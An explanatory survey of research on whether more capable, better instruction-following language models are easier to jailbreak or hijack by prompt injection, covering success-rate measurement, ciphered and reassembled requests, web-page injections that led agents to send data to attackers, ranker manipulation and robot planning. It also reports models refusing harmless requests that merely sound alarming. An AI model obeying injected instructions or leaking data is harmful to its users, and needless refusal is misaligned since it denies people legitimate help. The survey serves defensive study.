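# Does better instruction following make AI models easier to attack?

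## What does it mean for capability and vulnerability to be coupled?

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. A model with only this training makes a poor assistant because it may answer a question with more questions. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow instructions, and safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. People use the resulting models as chatbots, as agents that operate software such as browsers and email for a user, and as planners that break a task into steps for a robot. Attackers can write to all of these in plain language, just as other users do. Some researchers therefore suspect that capability and vulnerability are coupled, meaning that whatever makes a model better at doing what people ask may also make it easier to use for harm.

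Instruction following means doing what a prompt specifies, including its order, constraints and format. For example, if a user asks for a three-sentence summary of meeting minutes with decisions first and no names, a good instruction follower meets all three requirements. Structured output is a response in a prescribed machine-readable form, often JSON, a plain-text notation for labelled fields. A shop might have a model convert each customer email into a JSON record with a name, an order number and a complaint, and one missing bracket would make the record unreadable to the shop's software. Some developers guarantee the form with constrained decoding, which lets a model emit only the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a grammar or schema permits.

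A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. As a harmless example, suppose a developer trains a model to refuse crossword clues. A user who words a clue so that the model solves it anyway has jailbroken the model.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim: someone hides an instruction in data the model reads, and the model obeys it instead of the user. Researchers often test for this with harmless text. In one example from *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), the main instruction is to interpret a statute, and the injected instruction is an unrelated query. Each test query has a "witness" word. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains that this word almost certainly appears in the answer if the model followed the injection and almost never appears otherwise.

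An adversarial specification is an instruction, format or plan that someone has written so that following it faithfully causes harm. If it has several steps in a fixed order, it is an adversarial plan. For example, a kitchen robot might be given a plan to take the lid off a blender, pour in soup and press start. No single step looks alarming, but a robot that follows the plan faithfully will spray soup onto the ceiling. A robot too clumsy to remove the lid won't make this mess.

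### Three claims that sound like one

"Capability and vulnerability are coupled" can mean at least three things:

- Shared ability: an attack and a legitimate use draw on the same ability in the model.
- The trend: attackers succeed more often against more capable models.
- The floor: below some level of ability, attacks fail.

These claims are easy to confuse. Failure-First, an independent project that tests AI models under attack with robots in mind, states the shared-ability claim plainly when it writes that usefulness and vulnerability "share the same source". Elsewhere it offers a "capability-vulnerability coupling hypothesis" to explain why gradual manipulation over many turns worked far better on a large reasoning model than on a small one. That difference between models bears on the trend claim, but Failure-First uses it as evidence for shared ability. *Securing Large Language Models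 (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also mixes the claims. It reports that even models without instruction tuning tend to obey imperative phrasing, a habit it traces to the tutorials and forum posts in their training text. It also reports that models with higher generative quality gave in more often, and reads this as "a correlation between helpfulness and vulnerability". Both observations may be right, but a tendency to obey imperatives doesn't establish that more helpful models are more vulnerable.

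A fraudulent letter, like an honest one, works only on people who can read. But the best readers don't necessarily lose the most money, because they may also be the quickest to notice fraud. More capable models could also be easier to attack for reasons unrelated to any ability that attacks and legitimate instructions both rely on. For example, attackers would succeed more often against the most capable models on the market if those models came from developers who did too little safety training.

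The floor, meaning the minimum skill a model needs for an attack to work on it, is more similar to shared ability. An attack that needs a skill fails on a model that lacks it. But the floor may be so low that every model on sale meets it, as is surely the case for an attack that requires the model to understand one English sentence.

### Splitting success into factors

For an attack to achieve its aim, the model has to understand what the attack asks, go along with it, and then do it properly:

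$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{understands}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{understands}) \times P(\text{executes correctly} \mid \text{complies})$$

Here, "understands" means only that the model works out what the input asks for. Recognising the input as hostile belongs to the compliance factor, where it makes a refusal more likely. As long as "success" means that all of these things happened, the equation is the chain rule of probability and can't be false. How each factor changes as models get better is an open question. The numbers below are invented.

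| Model | Understands | Complies, if it understands | Executes correctly, if it complies | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Middling | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Strong | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Paying users and attackers both need the model to understand and execute instructions, and both abilities increase with each row of the table. The shared-ability claim therefore holds for every model. The trend claim is false, because attack success rises from the weak model to the middling one and then falls sharply as the strong model refuses more often. If compliance were 0.6 for every model, success would be 0.07, 0.43 and 0.58, and the trend would be upward. The direction of the trend depends on whether refusals grow faster than understanding and execution.

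*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) compared small models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. Models with higher scores refused openly harmful requests more often but tended to comply more often with certain disguised ones. The study's explanation is that better instruction following makes a model more likely to carry out a request whose harmful purpose it has missed. This fits the factorisation well, though a correlation across models can't show that instruction following is the cause.

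Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had already multiplied willingness by competence in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their automatic grader gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages two ratings, one for how specific the answer is and one for how convincing. They also found that a jailbreak can increase willingness while reducing competence. To test the effect on competence alone, they ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. The jailbreaks that worked best at getting safety-trained models to answer tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. This is the jailbreak tax, the loss in the quality of a model's work that the jailbreak itself causes.

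Stronger models seem to lose less of their capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models. The smaller Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, compared with 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort. On that evidence, the execution factor grows with ability, even under attack.

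### What counts as success

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed, but they don't agree on what counts as success. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of definitions from "non-refusal" to "operational". Under the non-refusal definition, any answer except a refusal counts, even if it is wrong. The operational definition requires an answer that is relevant to the harmful aim, factually correct, arranged in a workable order, and complete enough to use.

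This choice can reverse a trend without any change in how the models behave. If the models in the invented table never refuse a request they haven't understood, the share of attempts without a refusal is 0.97 for the weak model, 0.64 for the middling one and 0.11 for the strong one. Counting attempts without a refusal would therefore show vulnerability falling from the weak model to the middling one, while counting usable harm in the same transcripts would show it quadrupling.

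It is harder to say how far apart the two ends are in practice. Wu and colleagues built an evaluator that splits an answer into steps, checks each step by web search, identifies which steps depend on others, and scores from 0 to 1 whether a person could follow the result. They ran it on multi-step answers labelled as successful jailbreaks in four public collections. It rejected 22.1%, 34.7% and 51.0% of these answers in three of the collections, and none of the 77 in the fourth.

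The samples from the first three ranged from 49 to 68 answers, and Wu and colleagues call the rejections disagreements with the old labels because nobody adjudicated them independently. Their evaluator is also some way from the strict end. They gathered 154 model answers that sounded helpful but were deliberately wrong. The StrongREJECT grader counted 95.5% of these as jailbreaks, and the new evaluator counted 42.2%. For some requests, such as those for weapons of mass destruction, the non-refusal end is the right one, because a model should refuse to engage at all and even a wrong answer is a failure of policy.

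Researchers who agree on what counts as a successful attack can still get different results depending on the person or program that judges the outputs. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight evaluators from published studies on the same outputs. For one attack on two of Meta's models, human labels gave success rates of 4.2% for the older Llama-2 and 5.0% for the newer Llama-3, which is no real difference. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark gave 4.4% and 1.9%, making the newer model look safer, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, making it look less safe. The classifier had missed most of Llama-3's fake news and fake reviews, and the moderation tool had flagged refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and weapons. The classifier's gap is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and all the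 human labels came from one annotator. Even so, the disagreement matters because the trend claim relies on comparing older models with newer ones.

Failure-First retracted a claim of inverse scaling (a trend in which larger or more capable models do worse) after a more careful grader lowered one large model's measured attack success rate from 85.7% to between 4% and 17%.

Grading errors matter most when they differ between the systems being compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attackers actually succeed half the time against each of two systems, and a judge grades 80% of each system's outputs correctly. If the judge's mistakes tend to be false alarms on one system and misses on the other, the reported success rates average 0.60 and 0.46, respectively.

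Jailbreak scores also depend heavily on the number of attempts. In one published comparison, a new jailbreak method scored 0.89 and an older one 0.31, but the new method was given 392 attempts at each request and the older one was given one. At a 1% chance of success per attempt, 392 attempts produce at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues scored 0.83 on a small Llama 2 model with no jailbreak. They sent it each plain harmful request 50 times, with the randomness of its answers turned up.

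WASP, a test of browser agents on imitation Reddit and GitLab sites, measures attack success in two ways. As *Meta-SecAlign* explains, the intermediate attack success rate (ASR) counts an agent that turns to the injected task at any point, and the end-to-end ASR counts only an agent that completes it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the intermediate rate as the more cautious measure and reports 36.1% to 61.1% on the Reddit tasks for agents without its defence. That choice is sensible for building a defence, but the intermediate rate doesn't measure completion, so it can't show whether weaker agents start the injected task and then fail to finish it.

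A benchmark's design can also make attacks more likely to succeed. Agent Security Bench included the attacker's tools among the tools it gave the agent for each sub-task, whether or not the agent had selected them, and counted an attack as successful when the agent invoked one. When *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate dropped from 70% to 9.25%.

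### Two thresholds under one name

These distinctions matter most for small models, because two effects change their vulnerability in opposite directions. An attack fails on a model below the competence floor, which is the level of ability needed to understand and execute what the attack asks. But a weak model is also more likely to comply with an attack if it falls below the refusal threshold, the level of ability needed to reliably recognise and refuse harmful requests.

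The term "capability floor" has two meanings, sometimes within a single project. Failure-First's *The Capability-Safety Transition Zone* uses it for models too small to refuse, on which every attack should succeed. The project's own data did not support this hypothesis in its simple form. Failure-First's *Embodied Capability Floor and Action Space Hijack Experiment* uses the term for what harmful content very small models can produce. Readers should not confuse the two meanings, because they lead to opposite predictions about the same model.

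The weak model in the invented table is below both thresholds, and its attack success rate of 0.11 is weak evidence about its safety in general. That rate would rise to 0.77 for an easier attack that the model understood 95% of the time and executed correctly 90% of the time, with compliance still at 0.9. The strong model's rate would stay at about 0.10 if it still refused nine times in ten.

Some real attacks are easy in this sense. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) distinguishes hijacking an agent, which gives it new operations to perform, from manipulating the outcome of the task it already has. For example, a dishonest seller's hidden text might lead a shopping agent to buy a counterfeit instead of the item its user wanted, a mistake that any agent able to shop has the skill to make.

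A low attack success rate (ASR) also doesn't mean that a small model detected the attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested web-page injections and found that small models flagged the attack only 4.8% of the time, compared with 25.1% for closed-source models. The attacks succeeded on small models just 4.2% of the time, though this was the highest rate of any group, so detection can explain very few of the failed attacks.

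## Why might one ability serve both the user and the attacker?

The same ability may serve both the user and the attacker partly because text prediction, instruction tuning and safety training can teach a model conflicting lessons. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this training.

Wei and colleagues call one reason safety training fails "competing objectives". Instruction tuning trains a model to follow harmless requests, including requests about how to word an answer. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing the harmful part also means ignoring a harmless part. The model must then go against either its safety training or its instruction tuning, and sometimes it gives the harmful answer. They don't expect larger models to fix this, because the conflict lies in what developers reward. They cite InstructGPT, an early instruction-following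 model from OpenAI. Its training penalised it for drifting too far from the original text predictor, so even during safety training it was also being pushed to keep its old behaviour.

The other weakness is mismatched generalisation, which arises because models learn from far more varied text than safety training covers. A model might learn a text encoding from the web and follow instructions written in it without having been trained to refuse harmful requests in that form. For example, GPT-4 could follow instructions in an encoding that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read, and GPT-4's safeguards worked less well in that encoding.

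Of these two weaknesses, only mismatched generalisation predicts by itself that models will become easier to attack as they improve, because safety training may have missed any new skill. Competing objectives would keep models vulnerable, but wouldn't alone make them more so. Wei and colleagues therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter can't recognise a harmful message if it is unable to decode it, and human reviewers may struggle too. Wei and colleagues have only indirect evidence for both weaknesses, because they couldn't examine the inner workings of the commercial models they tested.

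Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) formalize part of this argument in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They use time-lock puzzles, messages that a sender can lock quickly but nobody can open without a long computation. They construct a model that has time to open such a puzzle and follow the harmful instruction inside. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell prompts containing these hidden instructions from innocent ones.

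The theorem shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but it doesn't show that filters fail on any model now on sale. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem also applies only to filters outside the model. A model that has solved the puzzle can read its contents, so the proof doesn't rule out that the model could refuse.

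### Instructions as programs

Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* that language models become more like ordinary computer programs as they get better at following instructions. They showed that ChatGPT could store a piece of text under a name, join two pieces, carry out instructions in order and choose between instructions depending on a condition. A user who wants party invitations with an extra paragraph for guests who have children needs most of these abilities. But together they amount to a crude programming language, which attackers can also use.

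In an attack called return-oriented programming, an attacker hijacks a program by chaining together fragments of code already in the computer's memory. Kang and colleagues see a model's text operations as similar fragments. They also borrow a result from the theory of computation, that no general method can predict what a sufficiently complex program will do without running it. By analogy, a filter that inspects prompts before the model runs will miss some harmful ones.

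The researchers tested three types of attack, which required a model to read disguised words, reassemble a request from pieces or sustain a fictional scene. The 25 scenarios covered hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. An attempt counted as a success if OpenAI's content filters didn't trigger and the model's answer wasn't useless. The reported percentages imply that 13 of the 25 scenarios succeeded without an attack, so only the other 12 could show whether an attack helped. The reassembly attack succeeded in 11 of those 12, and the other two types succeeded every time.

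That success rate is still high, but it doesn't establish why the attacks worked. Kang and colleagues offer the resemblance to programs as a hypothesis, and they don't use their success rates to compare better instruction followers with worse ones. They did compare how convincing different models' scam emails were, using human ratings from 1 to 5. The original GPT-3 scored 1.66, while the instruction-following text-davinci-003 scored 4.31 and ChatGPT 4.42. This supports the shared-ability claim for the execution factor, since a model that writes better emails for customers also writes better ones for fraudsters.

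*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) turns the programming argument into a proof. Suppose a model can transform its answer in any reversible way, such as with a cipher, and the user knows how to undo it. A filter that checks only the output can't distinguish a harmless sentence from a harmful one in disguise. If it must block every disguised version of a harmful answer, it has to block either everything or nothing.

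The proof assumes that the model carries out the transformation correctly, so it applies more fully as instruction following improves. Glukhov and colleagues note that models of the time often made mistakes on such tasks, but that letting them run code could fix this. Like Ball and colleagues' theorem, the proof concerns an outside observer. A model that enciphers its own answer starts from the plain version and could refuse at that point.

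Another attack in the same paper is harder for the model itself to resist. A user asks for several harmless components in separate conversations, then assembles them into something harmful. Better judgement doesn't help much here because the model never receives the requests together.

### The perfect follower

The argument for coupling is even simpler for agents, because an agent that followed instructions perfectly would carry out injected instructions exactly as written. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that automatically previews web links. Instructions hidden in a page led it to send data to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, but it never did so in 120 runs with clean pages. The researchers argue that stronger models may be at greater risk because they use tools more reliably, follow instructions more closely and handle multi-step tasks better.

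Lan and colleagues' experiments give this some support. When the hidden instructions required the agent to send the data in several pieces and keep track of them, the attack's success rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, depending on where in the page the instructions were. A more skilled agent might have made fewer mistakes. But they tested only one fairly small model, so their "capability–vulnerability trade-off" is a prediction.

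*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) infers a similar trade-off by comparing models. Gemma3-4B resisted injections better than Qwen3-4B but was also worse at its ordinary tasks, so some of its robustness may have come from an inability to follow complex instructions for using tools. That explanation is plausible, but the two models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides skill.

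The perfect-follower argument also depends on which instructions the model follows. In another of Lan and colleagues' experiments, the agent had standing instructions never to obey web content. It still sent data to the attacker in two thirds of 30 runs, whereas a model that followed those instructions perfectly would have ignored the injection. Perfect following leads to disaster only if the model gives injected instructions as much authority as legitimate ones, or mistakes them for part of its task.

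Capable models do make this mistake. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents, reports that GPT-5 often treated instructions in files and tool outputs as legitimate prerequisites for the user's task and carried them out. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the finished work would often have seen nothing wrong.

### Competence-danger coupling in robots

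Failure-First takes the shared-ability claim furthest. It argues that the skills that make a robot useful are often the same ones that make it dangerous, and calls this competence-danger coupling. For example, someone may tell a warehouse robot to stack a load on top of others when that load is 20% over the forklift's rated capacity. In its medical example, a clinician asks for the standard antibiotic for a patient who is allergic to it. Both instructions are ordinary, and the person giving them may mean no harm.

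The definition has three conditions. The skill must be one of the system's main uses, exercising it must cause harm in some physical contexts, and preventing the harmful uses must also prevent the corresponding harmless ones. Failure-First adds a coefficient:

$$\gamma(C) = \frac{\text{number of actions in } C \text{ that are useful in one context and harmful in another}}{\text{number of actions in } C}$$

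Here $C$ is the set of actions that make up a skill. If a robot arm has ten actions and nine of them are useful in some situations and harmful in others, $\gamma$ is 0.9. A filter that sees only the action could block every harmful action without losing a useful one if $\gamma = 0$, but if $\gamma = 1$ it can't block any harm without also blocking something useful.

This coefficient has been defined, but nobody has computed it for a real robot. Failure-First gives estimates, such as about 1.0 for handling objects, 0.9 for planning long tasks and 0.5 for producing a required format, but describes them as an analyst's judgements. The estimates also don't track its measured attack success rates. Attacks that exploit ordinary object handling have an estimated $\gamma$ of 1.0 and a measured success rate of 30%, while attacks on edge cases in a robot's range of movements have an estimated $\gamma$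 of 0.2 and a success rate of 80%. Both success rates come from small samples. The 30% may also be too low, since Failure-First suspects that its automatic grader misses many dangerous outcomes when the instruction looks harmless.

The coefficient is also easy to push towards 1, because an action counts if it is harmful in just one context. Handing someone a cup is harmful if the cup contains bleach. A robot that hands over thousands of cups of tea and one of bleach gets the same score for that action as a robot that serves bleach half the time.

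A high coefficient doesn't guarantee the third condition either. A robot that can weigh the load, or check the patient's record, can refuse the dangerous instruction and still accept the routine one. Failure-First likewise says that a model of physical consequences would allow a robot to be both safe and maximally useful, but argues that such models aren't yet reliable enough. So the coupling holds for a robot that sees only the text of its instructions, and weakens as the robot learns more about its surroundings.

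Competence-danger coupling also doesn't imply that better models are more vulnerable. Failure-First predicts that $\gamma$ should stay the same as models grow, because $\gamma$ depends on the skill and the environment. The one exception it allows is that more capable models may have a wider range of actions.

### Judgement is also an ability

All of these arguments are about abilities that serve both users and attackers. But a model also needs ability to resist an attack. An agent has to know whose instructions to follow, and a robot or chatbot has to foresee what would happen if it carried out a request.

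Current models are often poor at telling who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) finds that models judge the source of a text by how it sounds, even when the text is labeled with a different source. The degree of confusion, measured inside the model before it wrote anything, predicted whether an attack would succeed. Attacks on frontier models succeeded 60% of the time when they included text imitating the model's own reasoning, and almost never without it. On this account, a hijacked agent has misjudged who is giving the instructions, and making it worse at following instructions wouldn't correct that.

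Foreseeing consequences is a separate problem. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) wrote 600 requests that combine alarming or innocent wording with harmful or harmless results. Most of the models they tested relied too heavily on the wording, so they answered harmful requests that sounded innocent or refused harmless ones that sounded alarming. Models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other.

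The same researchers then trained two small models on 4,000 examples that reason about consequences. The share of persuasively worded harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled fell from 72.8% to 35.3%, while its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, barely changed. Training on the same requests with no written reasoning lowered the share to 37.3%. The difference between the two results is within the margin of error, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning about consequences caused the drop.

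The reasoning made more difference to how Mistral-7B handled harmless requests with alarming words. After training on examples without written reasoning, the share of these requests it answered fell from 70.7% to 41.9%. After training on examples that reasoned about consequences, the share was 67.9%, and the model resisted persuasive wording at least as well as it did when trained without reasoning. Learning to reason about consequences therefore helped the model refuse more selectively, even if it didn't clearly make the model refuse harmful requests more often.

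This ability doesn't always increase with model size. Larger Gemma 3 models complied more often with harmful requests on the benchmark, but Qwen2.5 models showed no steady trend with size. Compliance can also change while a model's general ability stays much the same. In *Meta-SecAlign*, the strongest of three undefended Llama models had the highest attack success rate, but training against injections lowered the rate for all three.

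### When does success rise with capability?

A shared ability alone doesn't settle whether vulnerability rises or falls, but it is possible to say exactly what does. None of the works above derives the following condition, which is simple arithmetic on the factorisation from the previous section. Call its three factors $u$ (understanding), $c$ (compliance) and $x$ (correct execution), so that success is $S = u \times c \times x$. For a weaker model 1 and a stronger model 2,

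$$\frac{S_2}{S_1} = \frac{u_2}{u_1} \times \frac{x_2}{x_1} \times \frac{c_2}{c_1}$$

Success rises only if this product is greater than 1. When the stronger model complies less often, its gains in understanding and execution have to outweigh the fall in compliance. For small changes the condition is approximately

$$\frac{\Delta u}{u} + \frac{\Delta x}{x} > -\frac{\Delta c}{c}$$

In words, success rises with capability only while the proportional gains in understanding and execution exceed the proportional fall in compliance.

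The invented models from the previous section show both cases. From the weak model to the middling one, understanding triples, execution doubles, and compliance falls by a third, so success quadruples. From the middling model to the strong one, understanding and execution together improve by a factor of only 1.33, while compliance falls to a sixth of its former value, so success drops sharply. The middling model complied 60% of the time, and the strong model would still have been safer than the middling one against this attack at any compliance rate below about 45%.

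The gains are also limited, because a probability can't exceed 1. The middling model already understands and executes the attack with a combined probability of 0.72, so more capable successors can raise that probability by at most a factor of 1.39. Once a model understands and executes an attack almost perfectly, its attack success rate is about equal to its compliance rate. The perfect-follower argument assumes that the compliance rate stays near 1, but that assumption is what's in dispute.

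One real trend comes close to this ceiling. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) embedded instructions in documents that conflicted with the model's task. For one such instruction, compliance rose from 26% to 74% to 95% across Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The smallest model stuck to its task mainly because it couldn't execute the competing instruction. Compliance almost tripled between the first two models and rose by a factor of 1.28 between the second and third. Since it can't exceed 100%, it could rise further by a factor of at most about 1.05.

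All of this holds for a fixed attack, but attackers can change theirs. Suppose an attacker tries a new kind of encoded request, and both models comply with 90% of the requests they decode. The middling model decodes only 5% of them and correctly executes half of those it complies with, so the attack succeeds about 2% of the time. The strong model decodes 95% and correctly executes 90% of those it complies with, so the attack succeeds 77% of the time. The old attack works on the strong model only 10% of the time, so a sensible attacker will use the new one. The strong model is then easier to attack than the middling one, even though it is much safer against the old attack, which both can carry out.

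The outcome depends on whether refusals carry over to the new attack. If the strong model refuses encoded requests as often as plain ones, compliance is 0.1 and the new attack succeeds only about 9% of the time. Mismatched generalisation is therefore the most important argument for a rising trend, because it is a reason to expect high compliance with requests that a model has only just become able to understand and execute. According to the programmable-computer argument, attackers also have many such requests to try, but we can't predict from that alone how often the model will refuse them.

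Attack success rates may therefore rise and then fall, even across one developer's models. *INFUSE*, which used a language model as judge, reports rates of 8.4% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-Nano, 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. This pattern is consistent with the factorisation, but its cause can't be identified from these three rates. GPT-5.4 might have refused more often or been better at telling which instructions came from its user.

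## Do better instruction followers obey injected instructions more often?

The perfect-follower argument suggests that better instruction followers should obey injected instructions more often, unless they prioritize the user's instructions. Researchers have tested this mostly on tasks that require only one response, such as translating a passage, answering a question about it, ranking it against others or grading it.

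### Copying and translating

The first evidence came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks, one of which was prompt injection. In that task, the prompt tells a model to copy or capitalise sentences and not to follow any instructions inside them. It then gives several worked examples, followed by a sentence that contains a command.

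The smallest models did badly because they couldn't copy or capitalise reliably. Performance improved with training compute up to about $10^{21}$ operations, then got worse in every series of models. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that models first learn to continue the pattern of the examples, and later become able to follow the injected command. The worst large models came from two series that developers had trained further on human ratings, which fits the idea that instruction tuning adds to the problem.

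The contest, though, scored models on the probability they assigned to the correct continuation, not on how often they obeyed. A model that is already wrong scores worse if it becomes more confident, even if it obeys no more often. Also, one of the two rated series was meant to receive its input as a dialogue but didn't.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, later ran the contest's eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance on six tasks fell and then recovered at the largest size, but performance on four, including injection, kept getting worse. Injection performance also recovered when the prompt included one solved item from the same test, but the model with 540 billion parameters still did little or no better than the one with 1 billion.

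Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, tested prompt injection on translation. They took 817 questions in English and four other languages, and added a sentence before each one telling the model to answer the question instead of translating it. They tested six model families with between 61 million and 175 billion parameters, though not every family in every language. They counted a response as a translation if it ended with a question mark. By this measure, the injection lowered average accuracy across the models from 90.4% to 62.9% for German to English, and from 73.1% to 48.6% for English to German.

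For OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, accuracy in translating injected questions from English into German and French peaked at the second or third of four sizes and dropped sharply at 175 billion parameters. But two later OpenAI models of the same size, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, reversed the drop. In one example, the older model answered a question about why veins look blue, in German, while the newer two translated the whole text, including the injected command. Sun and Miceli-Barone attribute the improvement to training on code, instruction tuning, or both. This comparison is more informative than most because the models are the same size but were trained differently, and those that understood instructions better kept to the task.

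Among the other model families, Llama2-chat, with three sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, got worse and then better as size increased. T5 and FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend. Llama 2 without instruction tuning seemed to get steadily worse with size when given no worked example, but much of that came from the scoring. When asked to translate from English, it often repeated the English question, which counted as a translation because it ended in a question mark. So a model that can't translate can look resistant to injection on this test.

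### Obeying the last instruction, or understanding the context

*Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this question directly. Li and colleagues had eight models answer users' questions from search results, using 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. Each search result ended with a second question, and the models were told to ignore any instructions in the search results. Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy on the user's question fell and which of the two questions the models tended to answer. They also list scores for seven of the models on AlpacaEval, a standard test of how well models follow users' instructions.

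That score predicted very little. Four models scored about 90%:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AlpacaEval score | Resistance to injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 70 | 92.7% | among the three weakest |
| Claude-2 | 137 | 91.4% | among the three strongest |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | 7 | 90.6% | among the three weakest |
| Vicuna-33B | 33 | 89.0% | among the three strongest |

The third of the weakest models, Alpaca-7B, scored only 26.5% on AlpacaEval. Seven models are too few to rule out a correlation, especially since the other six scored between 81% and 93%. But two models with almost the same score can differ greatly in how they treat an injected question.

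Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. Some models give too much weight to whichever instruction comes last. The less robust models did worse the closer the injected question was to the end of the search result, and most models did better when the user's question came after the search results instead of before them. Other models interpret the prompt as a whole and usually identify the right question, but an injected instruction can make them abandon it. When the injection began by telling the model to ignore what came before, the three most robust models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude-2 and Vicuna-33B) lost much more accuracy than the three least robust.

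The paper's abstract claims more generally that models with stronger understanding "tend to be more easily compromised". That's too strong, because these same models resisted the plain injections best. They also had more accuracy left to lose, whereas a model that already answers most injected questions can't get much worse.

Li and colleagues also tried injected instructions that had nothing to do with the passage, such as a request for a poem. These barely changed Zephyr and Alpaca's accuracy on the user's question, which suggests that the two models don't obey just any instruction near the end of a prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that these models have a limited grasp of context. The models may also treat a question about the passage, but not a request for a poem, as part of their task.

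### Ranking search results

A search engine can use a language model to rank results by relevance, which gives website owners a reason to hide instructions in their pages. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two types of attack in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*. One tells the model to choose the page that contains the instruction. The other redefines relevance so that this page fits the definition best. An attack succeeded if the model ranked a passage first with the injected instruction but not without it.

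These are the success rates when models chose between two passages, one of which ended with the injection. Each rate comes from 4,096 comparisons.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Names the answer | Redefines relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 1 | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3 | 4 | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3 | 12 | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-3 | 27 | 99.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 99.9% | 75.3% |
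| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 95.9% | 95.4% |

Google's Gemma-3 models come close to the pattern that the coupling argument predicts. Attack success rises with each increase in model size, except at the last step for the second attack. Part of the rise occurs because the smallest Gemma couldn't rank passages well even without an attack. Its ranking quality was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for an ordinary keyword search.

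The floor doesn't explain why the redefinition attack worked 92% of the time on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma but only 38% of the time on the 4-billion one, which ranked almost as well (0.67 versus 0.72). The larger model may have been better at applying the new definition or more willing to accept it, but success rates alone can't show which.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models show no such pattern. The attack that names the answer worked at least 90% of the time at every size, and best on the smallest model. Following this attack takes very little ability, so even the smaller models could do it. The redefinition attack's success rate fell from 75% to 3% between the smallest model and the next size up, and rose from 8% to 98% between 8 and 14 billion parameters.

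I would not rely much on the 75%, because a ranker that chose between two passages at random would switch to the injected one about half the time after any change to the text. Some of those successes may therefore be due to chance. The 8% isn't very stable either. Yin and colleagues set out to reproduce a 2025 study by Qian and colleagues, which had measured 27% for the same model and attack.

The same models and type of attack can also produce either an erratic trend or a regular one, depending on how many passages the model compares. When Qwen3 models had to pick the best of four passages, the redefinition attack's success rate rose steadily from 36.8% to 70.6%, 83.8% and 96.7%, then levelled off at 96.3%.

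Yin and colleagues also measured how much the attacks damaged a full page of search results, and conclude that the damage is greater for larger and more capable models. The attacks lowered the ranking quality of the largest Qwen3 model by 0.47 and of the smallest by 0.30, but both ended up at about 0.25. The larger model lost more because it had ranked better to begin with. The Gemma-3 results do support the conclusion, since the 12-billion-parameter model ended at 0.16 and the 4-billion one at 0.41. In these tests every irrelevant page carried an injection, which Yin and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice.

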